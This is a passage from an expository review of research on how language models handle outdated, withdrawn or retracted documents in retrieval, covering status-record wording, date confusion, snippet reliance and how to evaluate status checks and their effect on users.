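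When the prompt only introduced the document as retrieved and gave its year, the document overturned 16 of 53 correct medical answers by Llama 3.1 8B (30%) and 19 of 51 by Qwen2.5 7B (37%). When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the figures rose to 35 of 53 (66%) and 38 of 51 (75%). Developers often give assistants a similar instruction to keep them from making things up, but it could cause wrong answers when the collection contains outdated documents.

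A false status label can also do harm. Without the instruction, labeling the outdated document "most current" raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61%, though Llama's rose only from 30% to 34%.

With the instruction, the four open models that Ahmed and colleagues tested in every field lost 66% to 91% of their correct answers in medicine, 20% to 62% in law, 41% to 54% in platform policy and 17% to 35% in software. Larger models were not consistently safer. Llama 3.1 70B had the worst result in medicine, losing 58 of its 64 correct answers.

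GPT-5.5 did no better on medicine. Without documents, it answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly, depending on the field, but one outdated document made it lose 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine (89%), 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues don't state which prompt they used for GPT-5.5. Their appendix gives one "instructed" wording for all the behavioral runs, so they probably told it to follow the document. The 89% is therefore comparable with the 66% and 75%, but it is weak evidence of how GPT-5.5 treats a document that comes without instructions.

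Current documents also led six open models to the right answer 97% to 100% of the time on medical questions that the models had got wrong without a document. This suggests that models can use a correct status record when nothing else in the prompt contradicts it. It doesn't show that they can distinguish good documents from bad ones, because the prompt again included an instruction to follow the document, and a model that copied any document would score just as well.

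Each document in these tests was a single line stating the recommendation. Real guidelines and drug labels are much longer and contain clues to their age, so the rates may not apply to ordinary searches.

### A document's date is much less useful than its end date

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether models can tell when a document has stopped applying. For 50 reversals with a clear changeover date, they showed the model the same old document twice and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. The old answer was right on the earlier date, when the document still applied, but the model should have switched to the new answer on the later date.

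The second measure, G, captures how much the model changes its behavior between the two dates:

G = R(1) − R(0)

R(1) is how often the model gives the old answer while the document is still valid, and R(0) is how often it does so afterwards. A model scores 1 if it always switches correctly and 0 if it ignores the change of date, whether it always follows the document or never does.

Each model received three versions of the prompt. One gave only the dates of the document and of the question. The other two also included when the advice stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

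| Model | G with dates only | G with end date in a sentence | G with end date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models made the right switch in only 6 and 7 of the 50 cases with dates alone, but in 47 to 50 with the end date stated. The small models improved much less, so a clear record is not enough for every model.

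Models did poorly with dates alone partly because they lacked information. A rule from 2015 may still apply in 2026, and nothing in that prompt indicated a change, so a model could switch only if it recalled the reversal. Models recall recent changes less well. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered all of the long-settled medical questions correctly but 89% of the recent ones, and Qwen2.5 7B answered 97% and 61% correctly. A registry can supply the missing information by giving the date a rule stopped applying.

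The near-perfect scores probably overstate how well models would do in conversation. The models had to judge whether the document applied and then choose between two answers, whereas an assistant writes freely and nobody asks it to judge the document first.

A model may also judge a document outdated and still follow it. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B labeled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones, so its labels did not separate the two groups very well. When asked the medical questions and told to follow the document, it gave the outdated answer to 32 of the 53 questions it had known. Qwen2.5 7B mostly labeled the outdated documents "uncertain" and followed them at a similar rate. The labels and answers came from separate prompts, so the models answered without their own labels in the prompt.

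### Dates can also mislead

A status record may contain several dates, such as when a journal published the paper, when the journal retracted it and when the software last checked its status. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) showed that models can confuse such dates. The researchers gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with the time of its last edit and the date on which someone had supposedly collected it. The newer version had the right answer.

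The team then swapped the two collection dates, which were a day apart, so that the older version's date matched the date in the question. This change alone lowered the accuracy of five open models by 38 to 51 percentage points. Qwen2.5 72B fell from 77% to 28%. Telling the models not to choose by collection date barely helped.

Newer models did far better. The same swap changed the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by at most 2.3 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Oh and colleagues can't tell whether the improvement comes from better models or from the reasoning both do before answering. Letting Qwen3.5 35B reason first cut its loss from 30 points to 11, so reasoning probably explains some of it. But many products still run on small, cheap models, and for those it is safer to label each date clearly and leave out any the answer doesn't need.

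Software can also use dates to rank documents before the model sees them. Ahmed and colleagues built a collection with one current and two outdated documents per question. They ranked search results by giving equal weight to relevance and recency, with a small bonus for wording about supersession. When the dates were correct, this reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. For Qwen2.5 7B on law, the share fell from 64% to 54%.

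That still left more than half of the answers overturned in every combination of model and field. One reason may be that the ranking scaled each document's year against the whole collection, so a gap of two or three years between the old and new advice added little to the score. The gain mostly disappeared when documents had no dates, and the ranking never put the current document first when the dates were wrong. A developer who knows that a document has been replaced should therefore remove or label it, rather than rely on the ranking to put a newer one above it.

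### Models often answer without opening the page

A model can't act on a status it never reads. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) examined what search-enabled models read before they answer. It used 225 facts that had changed after February 16, 2026, the latest training cutoff any of the models reported. Sixty-two were new clauses in FDA drug labels, and the rest covered company finances, sports transfers, deaths, changes of senior officers and reclassified chemicals.

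In one case, the team asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. Luna ran one search, got 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site.

Luna usually did better than this. With its normal web search, it answered 93.5% of direct questions correctly. But in 53.6% of its search episodes, it opened no page and relied on the snippets shown in the search results.

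To compare models fairly, Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same ten saved search results for each fact. Answers were outdated 6.4% of the time (87 of 1,366) when the model relied on snippets alone, 1.7% when it opened a page but didn't cite it, and 1.3% (8 of 632) when it cited a page it had opened.

These rates don't prove that reading the page prevents errors, because the model that skipped pages most often, Qwen3 8B, was also the least accurate, and many of the failures were on sports questions. But on direct questions that asked for a source, the page cited for an outdated claim contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases, so a user could have caught those errors by following the link.

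Snippets contained the new label information for only 5 of the 62 FDA facts, compared with 34 of 47 sports transfers. An assistant that reads only the results page will usually miss a new warning, even if the right label is listed first. A lookup that returns the warning itself avoids this problem, because the model doesn't have to decide whether to open a result.

### What happens when the page is already in the prompt

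Walters and colleagues ran a more direct test of the effect of reading, using 50 athletes who had changed clubs. For each athlete, the models had to judge a claim that named the old club. They had either no evidence, the ten search results with tools for opening them, or the athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt.

| Model | Accepted the outdated claim with no evidence | With search results | With the page in the prompt |
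|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma 4 made no errors once it had the page. In all 14 of its failures with search results, it had not opened any pages. Part of the other two models' improvement may have a simpler cause, since only about four of the ten listed pages could be opened.

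Qwen3 did worse with the page than with no evidence. Without evidence, it may have been rejecting claims it couldn't confirm, which is always correct in a test where every claim is false. The page also often mentions the old club, so the extra text might have made the false claim seem more familiar. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Repeating the question after each opened page also helped. In another task, models had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts. When the team reran 157 failures with the question repeated, the models got 41 right (26%). The gain ranged from 1 of 22 failures for Gemma 4 without reasoning to 4 of 7 for Gemma 4 with reasoning. Because the team reran only the failures, some of the gain could be luck, and it is unknown whether repeating the question would make right answers wrong.

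It remains unclear why a model sometimes repeats the old fact even when given the correct page. Walters and colleagues measured how strongly three open models favored each club at successive layers, the processing steps between reading the prompt and producing a word. In the failed cases for Qwen3 and GPT-OSS 20B, the new club led at first but the old one overtook it in the last layers, so the page had influenced the models without changing their answer. In Gemma 4, the old club stayed ahead. These measurements don't explain the failure, because the team did not alter the layers to see what would change the answer.

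It is also odd that so many of the failures involved sports, since a player's club usually appears in the first line of the Wikipedia page, while changes to a drug label are deep in long sections. Perhaps models have seen a famous player's old club so often in training that it is harder to override than an obscure clause in a label. If so, outdated information about a well-known drug might be harder to correct than outdated information about a rare one.

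### An empty result can silence a model's doubts

Most status checks find no change, so it matters how models react to an empty result. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested models as draft checkers, using 48 technical standards for the internet that newer standards had replaced. The checker saw an answer that cited the old standard, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The team removed any sentence that mentioned the replacement, so the checker had to infer it.

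When the checker also received a correct status line from a registry, it caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, depending on the model. The team then deleted half the registry's entries, so the status line wrongly described 24 old standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each model caught.

| Model | No status line | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", marked as unverified | "In force", with a warning that the registry is incomplete |
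|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Gemini went from catching 23 errors to catching one, and it approved the answer without comment in all the other cases. The phrase "no replacement recorded" was true but worked little better than "in force". The models treated a gap in the registry as proof that the standard was current.

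Warning the models that the registry was incomplete restored most of the lost catches, except in Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms. Shah and colleagues had included 48 older standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced. Without a status line, GPT-5.5 wrongly called 8 of them replaced. With a correct line it made no such errors, but adding the warning brought the number back to 8. The models seem to have gone back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the registry.

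For retractions, trusting an empty result usually does little harm, because the model rarely has any other sign of the retraction. The risk is greater when a search has also found a retraction notice that the database lacks, because the empty result could lead the model to dismiss the notice, which is better evidence.

The retrieval system described in *post-graph-rag* (2026) can store the dates between which a fact holds, and it marks replaced facts instead of deleting them, which helps with questions about the past. But it treats a fact with no dates as true at all times. Although this default is convenient for a novel, it is risky for a drug label.

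### What a status record should contain

No study has tested a complete status record in an assistant, so any design is an inference from these results. The best evidence on wording comes from Shepard's *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026). Llama 3.1 8B read a long text containing one outdated fact, and a one-sentence correction. Shepard kept only questions that the model answered incorrectly from the outdated text and correctly from a corrected version, so any correct answer came from the correction.

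The model used the correction on about 93% of questions when the correction identified the question it answered, on 44% when it contained only the new fact, and on 11% when it contained only a labeled value. At 11% uptake, the drug check in the earlier example would be slightly worse than not checking. These rates come from one small model and invented facts, although an informal test of Qwen3 8B suggested the same pattern.

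Many databases return a labeled value, the form that worked worst. Suppose someone asks an assistant about treatments for follicular lymphoma, and the search finds an old article recommending Tazverik. A weak status record might read:

> Tazverik (tazemetostat). Status: withdrawn. Updated: December 4, 2026.

A stronger one would be:

> Doctors can no longer prescribe Tazverik (tazemetostat) for follicular lymphoma. Ipsen withdrew it for all uses in all of its markets in March 2026, after trial patients developed new blood cancers. Recommendations to use it stopped applying then. (Source: Ipsen, checked December 5, 2026.)

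The stronger record names the question, as Shepard's results suggest, and gives the end date that the large models needed in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues. It also connects the withdrawal to the article, so the model doesn't have to infer that the article is out of date. With the weaker record, a model could mistake the update date for the withdrawal date.

Ordinary code could generate this text by filling in a template with the drug, the condition, the date and the reason. The template would need a different question for a recall or a new boxed warning, because the answer to "Can doctors still prescribe it?" would be yes.

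An empty result needs its own wording, which for a paper might be "No retraction on record for this DOI as of December 5, 2026. The database misses some retractions. If a document below is a retraction notice for this paper, follow the notice." Naming the specific evidence that should override the registry may prevent some of the false alarms that a general warning caused, but nobody has tested this.

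### Where the record should appear

The record should probably come right before the question, or right after the documents if the question comes first. In *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), users in simulated conversations changed their preferences several times. Seven open models, asked for the latest preference, were right 5% to 47% of the time. Stating the current preference just before the question raised their accuracy to between 65% and 99%.

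Repeating the old information near the question can instead make outdated answers more common. When Guo and colleagues moved a reminder of a past preference closer to the question, clearly marked as past, Qwen2.5 7B's rate of outdated answers rose from 15% to 37%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers with the reminder in either position. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), which tested 39 models, also found that earlier values interfere with later ones. A status record should therefore state what has changed without restating the old advice in detail.

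A lookup should also give the current status rather than the full history. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs with 2,048 changes and asked about the final state. Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Opus 18, but both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt contained only the final state. No drug has a history that long, but a regulation with dozens of amendments might cause similar errors. Software can work out which version applies before the model sees it.

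For the same reason, the software should send only the records needed to answer the question. In Shepard's test, only one correction was relevant to the question, and the model's use of it fell from 34% to 9% as the total number of corrections grew from 1 to 512.

### Strong wording also strengthens mistakes

If models readily follow a record, they will follow it as readily when it is wrong. When Shepard replaced the new fact with a false one but kept the wording that named the question, the model adopted the false fact 88% of the time. This is another reason to take only short, fixed fields from the registry and use the developer's template for the wording.

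Models also tend to trust tools over their own memory. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) gave open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters correct or incorrect tool results. The four models trained to follow instructions accepted a correct result 86% to 93% of the time when their own answer had been wrong. When their own answer had been right and the tool was wrong, they kept it only 7% to 17% of the time.

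These models accepted tool results far more often than Shepard's model accepted an ordinary correction, perhaps because the tool results contradicted only the models' memory. In Shepard's test, the outdated text was also in the prompt. Checking the status of a retrieved paper is closer to Shepard's test, so a developer shouldn't assume that the model will follow the record just because it came from a tool.

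A false record is most likely to reach the model through a wrong match. If the software confuses bromfenac eye drops with the withdrawn painkiller, the model would receive a firmly worded record that doctors can no longer prescribe the drops. The software should use the firm wording only when the product, route and country all match. Otherwise, the record should name the withdrawn product and include a note that the user's product may be different.

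A model can retrieve the correct record and still fail to act on it, so it helps to check the draft as well, as Osama and colleagues' auditor was meant to do for drugs. A model can also discard too much. When it accepts a retraction, it still has to keep the conclusions that other evidence supports. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) studies this problem.

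## How to test whether a check improves the answers

A fair test has to count the answers that a status check makes worse as well as those it corrects, because a changed answer may not be a better one. For example, the soy paper was retracted for duplication, which is not evidence against the claim that soy labels affect taste. In other cases, several sound studies still support a retracted paper's conclusion.

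### Losing one reason but keeping the answer

In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi, of the South Korean university KAIST, tested ten open-weight models on a simple choice. Three candidates have scores, and one also has priority. The model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. After the model chooses, the user retracts the statement about priority and asks again. The answer should stay the same in half of the cases, because the candidate who had priority also has the highest score, and change in the other half.

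The models got nearly every initial choice right. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. Many seem to have treated a candidate who lost priority as disqualified. OLMo-3 7B scored 98.9% when the answer should change and 0.2% when it should stay the same. A program that always dropped the original candidate would score about the same. In one case, two Gemma models' written explanations gave "the highest score at 774" as the reason for picking a candidate, although the original candidate had 837.

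A developer can't use the average to predict how a particular model will behave, because models differ widely. When the answer should stay the same, Qwen3 32B was right 97.8% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 91.1%, but Qwen3 14B only 17.1%.

Asking the models for a brief reason before the answer raised their accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5% when the answer should stay. It barely lowered accuracy when the answer should change. Instructions helped much less. Across four tasks and five models, telling the model to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy on answers that should stay by an average of 3.2 percentage points, while general advice to be careful raised it by 1.4 points.

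Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, brought all five models to almost 99% accuracy or higher on the candidate task when the answer should stay. But the same training raised average accuracy on each of the other three tasks by only 2 to 6 points, and Llama's accuracy on one of them fell by almost 11 points. Training a model on retracted papers might therefore do little to improve how it handles withdrawn drugs.

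In two sets of logic puzzles, the models again did worse when the answer should stay the same (31% and 29%) than when it should change (81% and 42%). The correct new answer in those puzzles was always "unknown", which favors a model that says "unknown" after any withdrawal. But the models did not overreact on every task. When they had to track where people had moved, they did somewhat better when the answer should stay the same (64.5%) than when it should change (56.4%).

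All four tasks are artificial, with short, fixed answers and all the remaining evidence in the prompt. When a journal retracts a real paper, an assistant has to find the other studies and judge how good they are. The models are also fairly small, at 4 to 32 billion parameters, and newer ones that reason before answering would probably do better on tasks like these.

### How often a retraction changes the conclusion

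How much overreaction matters depends on how often the remaining evidence supports the same conclusion. The best estimate comes from medical trials. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, the first study from the VITALITY project, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) looked for meta-analyses that had used any of 1,330 retracted trials. A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate. The team recalculated 3,902 of these meta-analyses without the retracted trials.

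| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Whether the result was statistically significant | 16.0% |
| Either of these | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

In roughly four out of five cases, the result kept both its direction and its significance. This is only a rough guide to how often an assistant's answer should change. A result whose p-value moves from 0.04 to 0.06 loses significance, but that would hardly justify a new answer. An effect that shrinks by 60% might well justify one, even if it stays significant.

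Removing retracted trials is more likely to change the result of a small meta-analysis. The odds that the effect changed direction were 2.6 times as high with 10 studies as with 20 or more. In one review of the anti-nausea drugs droperidol and granisetron, all 19 trials together showed a 36% difference in the risk of nausea, but the three unretracted trials showed no clear difference. In 5% of the affected meta-analyses, journals had retracted every trial. An assistant that relies on the only study of a question would likewise have no evidence left if a journal retracted that study.

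In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues reported a much higher figure, judging that 45 of 88 reviews and guidelines (51%) would probably have different findings without the retracted trials they cited. The figure may be higher partly because they counted whole publications, which can contain many findings, and estimated the impact instead of recalculating the results. All the retracted trials also came from one research group, whose work may have been unusually influential.

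These base rates matter because a test in which half the answers should change can make a model that overreacts look better than it would in use. Half of the answers in the KAIST candidate task should have changed, and the models' overall accuracy was 69.9%. If only 20.6% should have changed, the same models would have been right about 56% of the time, while a model that never changed its answer would have been right 79% of the time. This calculation is only an illustration, because choosing a candidate is nothing like weighing medical trials.

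### Why a log of lookups is not enough

A developer may already have a log of every lookup, with the time, the item and the result. The developer can use it to check whether the registry was available and whether the software found the right record, but not whether the lookups improved the answers, because the log doesn't include what the assistant would have written without them.

In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, Turk (2026) gave six models the charts of cancer patients, changed whether a patient had had surgery, and recorded whether the recommended treatment changed as it should. In one version, the models had to fetch the chart section by section. All six made seven or eight requests per case and opened the section on procedures about equally often. Five of them responded to the change more often than when they had received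 the chart in the prompt. GPT-5.4 scored 0.05 out of 1 both times, even though its log would have looked normal.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, came closer to measuring the effect of each call. Their agent answered questions about images using tools such as text recognition and object detection, and they had it give an answer immediately before and after every call. Of 15,782 calls, 11.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one, 9.9% turned a right answer into a wrong one, and 78.3% left the answer unchanged. The net gain was about two correct answers per 100 calls, which a list of successful calls would not have shown.

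A retraction registry is more reliable than a program that identifies objects in photographs, so status checks should do harm less often. But probably far more than 78% of them will change nothing, because nearly every item is still valid. Comparing the answers just before and after a check is an imperfect measure, since a check can prove useful several steps later. The most direct method is to run the whole task with and without the check.

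### Four versions of each question

A good test pairs each withdrawn paper, drug or ruling with a valid one that is as similar as possible. The match for the TIGIT paper might be another immunology paper from the same journal and year with a similar number of citations. The questions about both should have the same form, so that the model can't guess from the wording which one was withdrawn.

The model then answers each question four times, in separate conversations. Only the status information differs.

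| Status information | What a good answer does for a withdrawn item | What a good answer does for a valid item |
|---|---|---|
| No lookup | Gives whatever the model and documents support; this is the baseline | The same |
| Lookup returns "valid" | Still mentions a retraction notice if one is among the documents | Stays as good as the baseline |
| Lookup returns "withdrawn" | Reports the withdrawal and keeps only what other evidence supports | Points out any sign that the record belongs to something else |
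| Lookup fails | Stays as good as the baseline and says that the check failed | The same |

Half of the lookup results are deliberately false. Some list a withdrawn item as "valid", as could happen if the registry had a gap. These can show whether a reassuring result stops the model from flagging problems it would otherwise flag, as happened with Gemini in the tests by Shah and colleagues. Other results list a valid item as "withdrawn" to simulate a wrong match, such as confusing bromfenac eye drops with the withdrawn bromfenac painkiller. The failed lookup tests whether the model invents a status.

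False records are hard to write well. Turk automatically deleted or replaced text in charts, and medical reviewers flagged 29 of 49 surgery examples as incoherent. If a program deletes an operation from one section of a chart but another section still implies it, a model may reasonably treat the deletion as a clerical error and keep its advice, which the scoring would count as a failure. The developer should therefore read the complete prompt for each item. For example, an item would be unfair if it returned "withdrawn" for a paper but also included a notice reinstating it.

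Turk also set the expected change for each edit before running any model, which makes it harder to adjust the scoring to suit the results. For a status check, the developer would write down in advance whether or not each conclusion should still hold after the withdrawal. The test should include withdrawn items of both kinds and report their results separately.

All four versions need the same instructions and the same freedom to decline, which the two arms of the drug experiment by Osama and colleagues did not have.

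The four versions measure how the model reacts to a record, but not how often the real registry returns the right one. To measure that, the developer should also run the complete check on the same questions with real lookups, including any that fail.

### Scoring the conclusion, the disclosure and the citation

A single score would hide important differences between answers. For example, someone might ask which treatments exist for follicular lymphoma when the documents include an old article recommending Tazverik.

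| Answer | Conclusion | Disclosure | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends other treatments from current sources and never mentions Tazverik | Right | Missing | Right |
| Cites Ipsen's withdrawal notice but still recommends Tazverik | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Reports the withdrawal and recommends other treatments, but cites the old article for them | Right | Right | Wrong |

Turk's scale gives half a point to a model that acknowledges a change but keeps its old recommendation, so the second answer would get partial credit although it is the most dangerous of the three. With separate scores, a developer can see that the model read the record and failed to act on it.

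Disclosure also needs a score for valid items, where the right result is to give no warning. After a failed lookup, the answer should say that the assistant could not check the status. (The measure P from Ahmed and colleagues would not be enough here, because it can't count the answers a check fixes.)

A second model can do much of the scoring, but people should review a sample. In Turk's study, the scoring model agreed exactly with the majority of three medical reviewers on 69 of 100 examples. Average scores agreed more closely, so automatic scoring is probably safer for comparing two systems than for judging a single answer.

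### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests the complete check on 100 withdrawn and 100 valid items and scores only the conclusion. These numbers are invented.

| Result | Withdrawn items | Valid items |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the check | 16 | 88 |
| Fixed by the check | 54 | 2 |
| Broken by the check | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong with and without the check | 26 | 2 |
| **Correct without the check** | **20** | **96** |
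| **Correct with the check** | **70** | **90** |

Correct answers rise from 116 to 160 over all 200 items, but this gain may overstate how much the check helps in real use, because half of the test items are withdrawn and the real share is far smaller.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 real questions involve a withdrawn item. On those 100 questions, the check adds 50 correct answers. On the other 9,900, it lowers accuracy by six percentage points, a loss of 594 correct answers. Overall, the assistant gives 544 fewer correct answers with the check than without it. At these accuracy rates, the check improves overall accuracy only if more than about 10.7% of questions involve a withdrawn item.

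*Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind. A model answered 171 questions from MMSearch, a search-oriented benchmark, with and without tools for searching and for enlarging parts of an image. It got 86 right only with the tools and 2 right only without them. The gain is large, but like the column of withdrawn items, the benchmark favors questions that call for a search. The result therefore provides little information about how the tools would affect performance on questions the model can already answer.

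### Whether the difference could be chance

The developer in the example should also ask whether another 200 items would give a similar result. Because the same questions appear with and without the check, the right tool is a paired test. McNemar's test ignores the questions that were right both times or wrong both times and compares the numbers fixed and broken. If the check had no effect, a change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

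χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

where b is the number of answers fixed and c the number broken. If the check has no effect, values above 3.84 occur about 5% of the time. For the withdrawn items, the statistic is (54 − 4)² / 58, or about 43, so chance is not a plausible explanation. For the valid items it is (2 − 8)² / 10, or 3.6, just below the threshold.

The formula is unreliable when only ten answers have changed, but the exact probability is easy to calculate. Ten coin tosses split 8 to 2 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 11% of the time. The evidence for the estimated loss of 594 correct answers is therefore weak. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1,200 to practically none.

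Most of the uncertainty comes from the valid items, so collecting more withdrawn ones would hardly help. Valid items are also much easier to find. If the developer tested 1,000 of them and found the same rates, with 20 answers fixed and 80 broken, the estimated loss would narrow to between about 400 and 780 answers.

Language models can answer the same question differently on different days, so some of the changes may not come from the check. Running the no-lookup version twice shows how many answers change even without the check. The developer should also not count ten questions about one drug as ten independent items, since one wrong match could spoil all ten.

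### When some errors do more harm than others

So far, the example treats every wrong answer as equally bad. With 50 correct answers gained and 594 lost, the check is still worthwhile if an error about a withdrawn item is more than about 12 times as harmful as an error about a valid one.

The earlier decision rule used assumed harms of $5,000 for outdated drug advice and $200 for a false alarm. At those values, the check prevents $250,000 of harm and causes $118,800, so it is worth having even though it makes the assistant wrong more often. For the trivia question about soy labels, where an outdated answer does $1 of harm and a false alarm does 10 cents, the check causes $59.40 of harm and prevents only $50.

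Whether the check is worth running depends on how rare withdrawn items are. If they account for one question in 2,000, as the drug example assumed, the check gains only 2.5 correct answers per 10,000 questions and loses about 600. For the check to break even, an error about a withdrawn drug would have to be 240 times as harmful as an error about a valid one. If those errors cost $5,000 and $200 respectively, the check would pay off only if the loss of correct answers on valid items fell from 6% to about 0.6%.

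A needless or exaggerated warning can also do far more than $200 of harm. From 2003, the FDA warned that antidepressants may be associated with suicidal thoughts and behavior in young people, and wanted doctors to monitor them more closely. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024) reviewed the 11 studies with the strongest designs. The only one that measured monitoring found no evidence that it increased. Several found that young people received less mental health care, and poisonings with psychiatric drugs and suicide deaths then rose markedly. These studies can't rule out every other cause, but they are a good reason not to assume that scaring people away from a treatment is a minor error.

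### Whether people act on a notice

Even a correct answer with a clear warning helps only if the reader acts on it, and notices to researchers have had disappointing results. DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre randomly split 15,921 retracted articles into two groups for the RetractoBot trial, reported in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*. In early 2024 they sent almost 247,000 emails to authors who had cited articles in one group. Over the following year, the two groups' citation rates did not differ significantly.

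Of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question, 80.6% had not known about any of the retractions in the email. Only about 6% of the emails led to an answer, so this figure may not represent everyone who was emailed.

The trial is weak evidence against status checks, because the emails went to people who had already cited the article. Many of its future citations would come from authors who never received an email. A status check informs someone who is about to use the paper.

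Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* (2026) describes an analysis of 172 trial papers by the nutrition researcher Zatollah Asemi. Retractions, expressions of concern and other notices had little effect on how often people cited the papers, possibly because the notices came late. Journals published them an average of five years after the papers, when citations had typically peaked or were close to it. Jodi Schneider, who studies retractions, doubts that results for one author apply more widely.

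Authors rarely correct work that relied on a retracted trial. When Avenell and colleagues emailed authors about 86 reviews and guidelines, roughly half replied, but only nine of the publications had been corrected a year later. Emailing three authors instead of one brought more replies but no more corrections. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* gives 5% as the share of affected systematic reviews that are corrected. An assistant therefore can't assume that a review's authors have removed a retracted trial.

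Notices might work better while authors can still easily revise. According to the *FLoRA CITATION IMPACT EXPLORER*, Wallrich, Vaz and colleagues published a plan in March 2026 for a randomized trial that will notify preprint authors about replication studies. The trial could show whether this timing helps, though it covers replications rather than retractions.

Doctors respond to some drug warnings, especially when choosing a new treatment. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* (Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2026) examines a March 2020 boxed warning about possible psychiatric side effects. The rate at which patients started montelukast fell by nearly 30%, but overall use among people with asthma fell by only about 5% in two years. Patients who had taken the drug without problems may have had good reason to continue. The COVID-19 pandemic, which began around the same time,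 may also have affected these figures, although use of other non-inhaled asthma drugs kept rising.

A fall in prescribing after a warning does not prove that the warning caused it. Prescriptions of fluoroquinolones, a group of antibiotics, declined after the FDA added boxed warnings. *Fluoroquinolone prescribing to older adults following FDA boxed warnings* (Jia, Flory and colleagues, 2026) compared them with macrolides, antibiotics with overlapping uses and no new warnings. Prescriptions of both had been declining, and after the 2016 warning the trend for fluoroquinolones did not change relative to the trend for macrolides. The data did not include the reason for each prescription, so the warning might still have reduced use for the infections it covered.

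Computer alerts that appear while a doctor is prescribing resemble status checks more closely. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, and 84% of the studies reported better prescribing. That figure was 89% for non-randomized studies and 62% (8 of 13) for randomized trials. Fewer than one study in six measured what happened to patients.

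One alert in that review almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic. The combination can be dangerous, but the alert delayed the antibiotic for some patients who needed it and led doctors to stop warfarin by mistake in others. The researchers ended the trial early. An assistant that withholds an answer whenever it finds a warning could cause similar harm.

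The effect of a warning may also wear off. *Changes in the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl between 2018 and 2022* notes that prescribing often returns to its old level after a safety alert. In the Spanish province studied, the first alert had a limited effect, and use fell substantially only after the authorities introduced stricter measures.

The developer of an assistant with many users could measure their response directly by turning the status check on for a random half of them. In a practice task, each person would read an answer and then choose a treatment or decide whether to cite a paper. The task should include treatments and papers that are still valid, to detect when an unnecessary warning leads someone to reject a good treatment. Repeating the task after a few months would show whether users still read the warnings once they are used to them.
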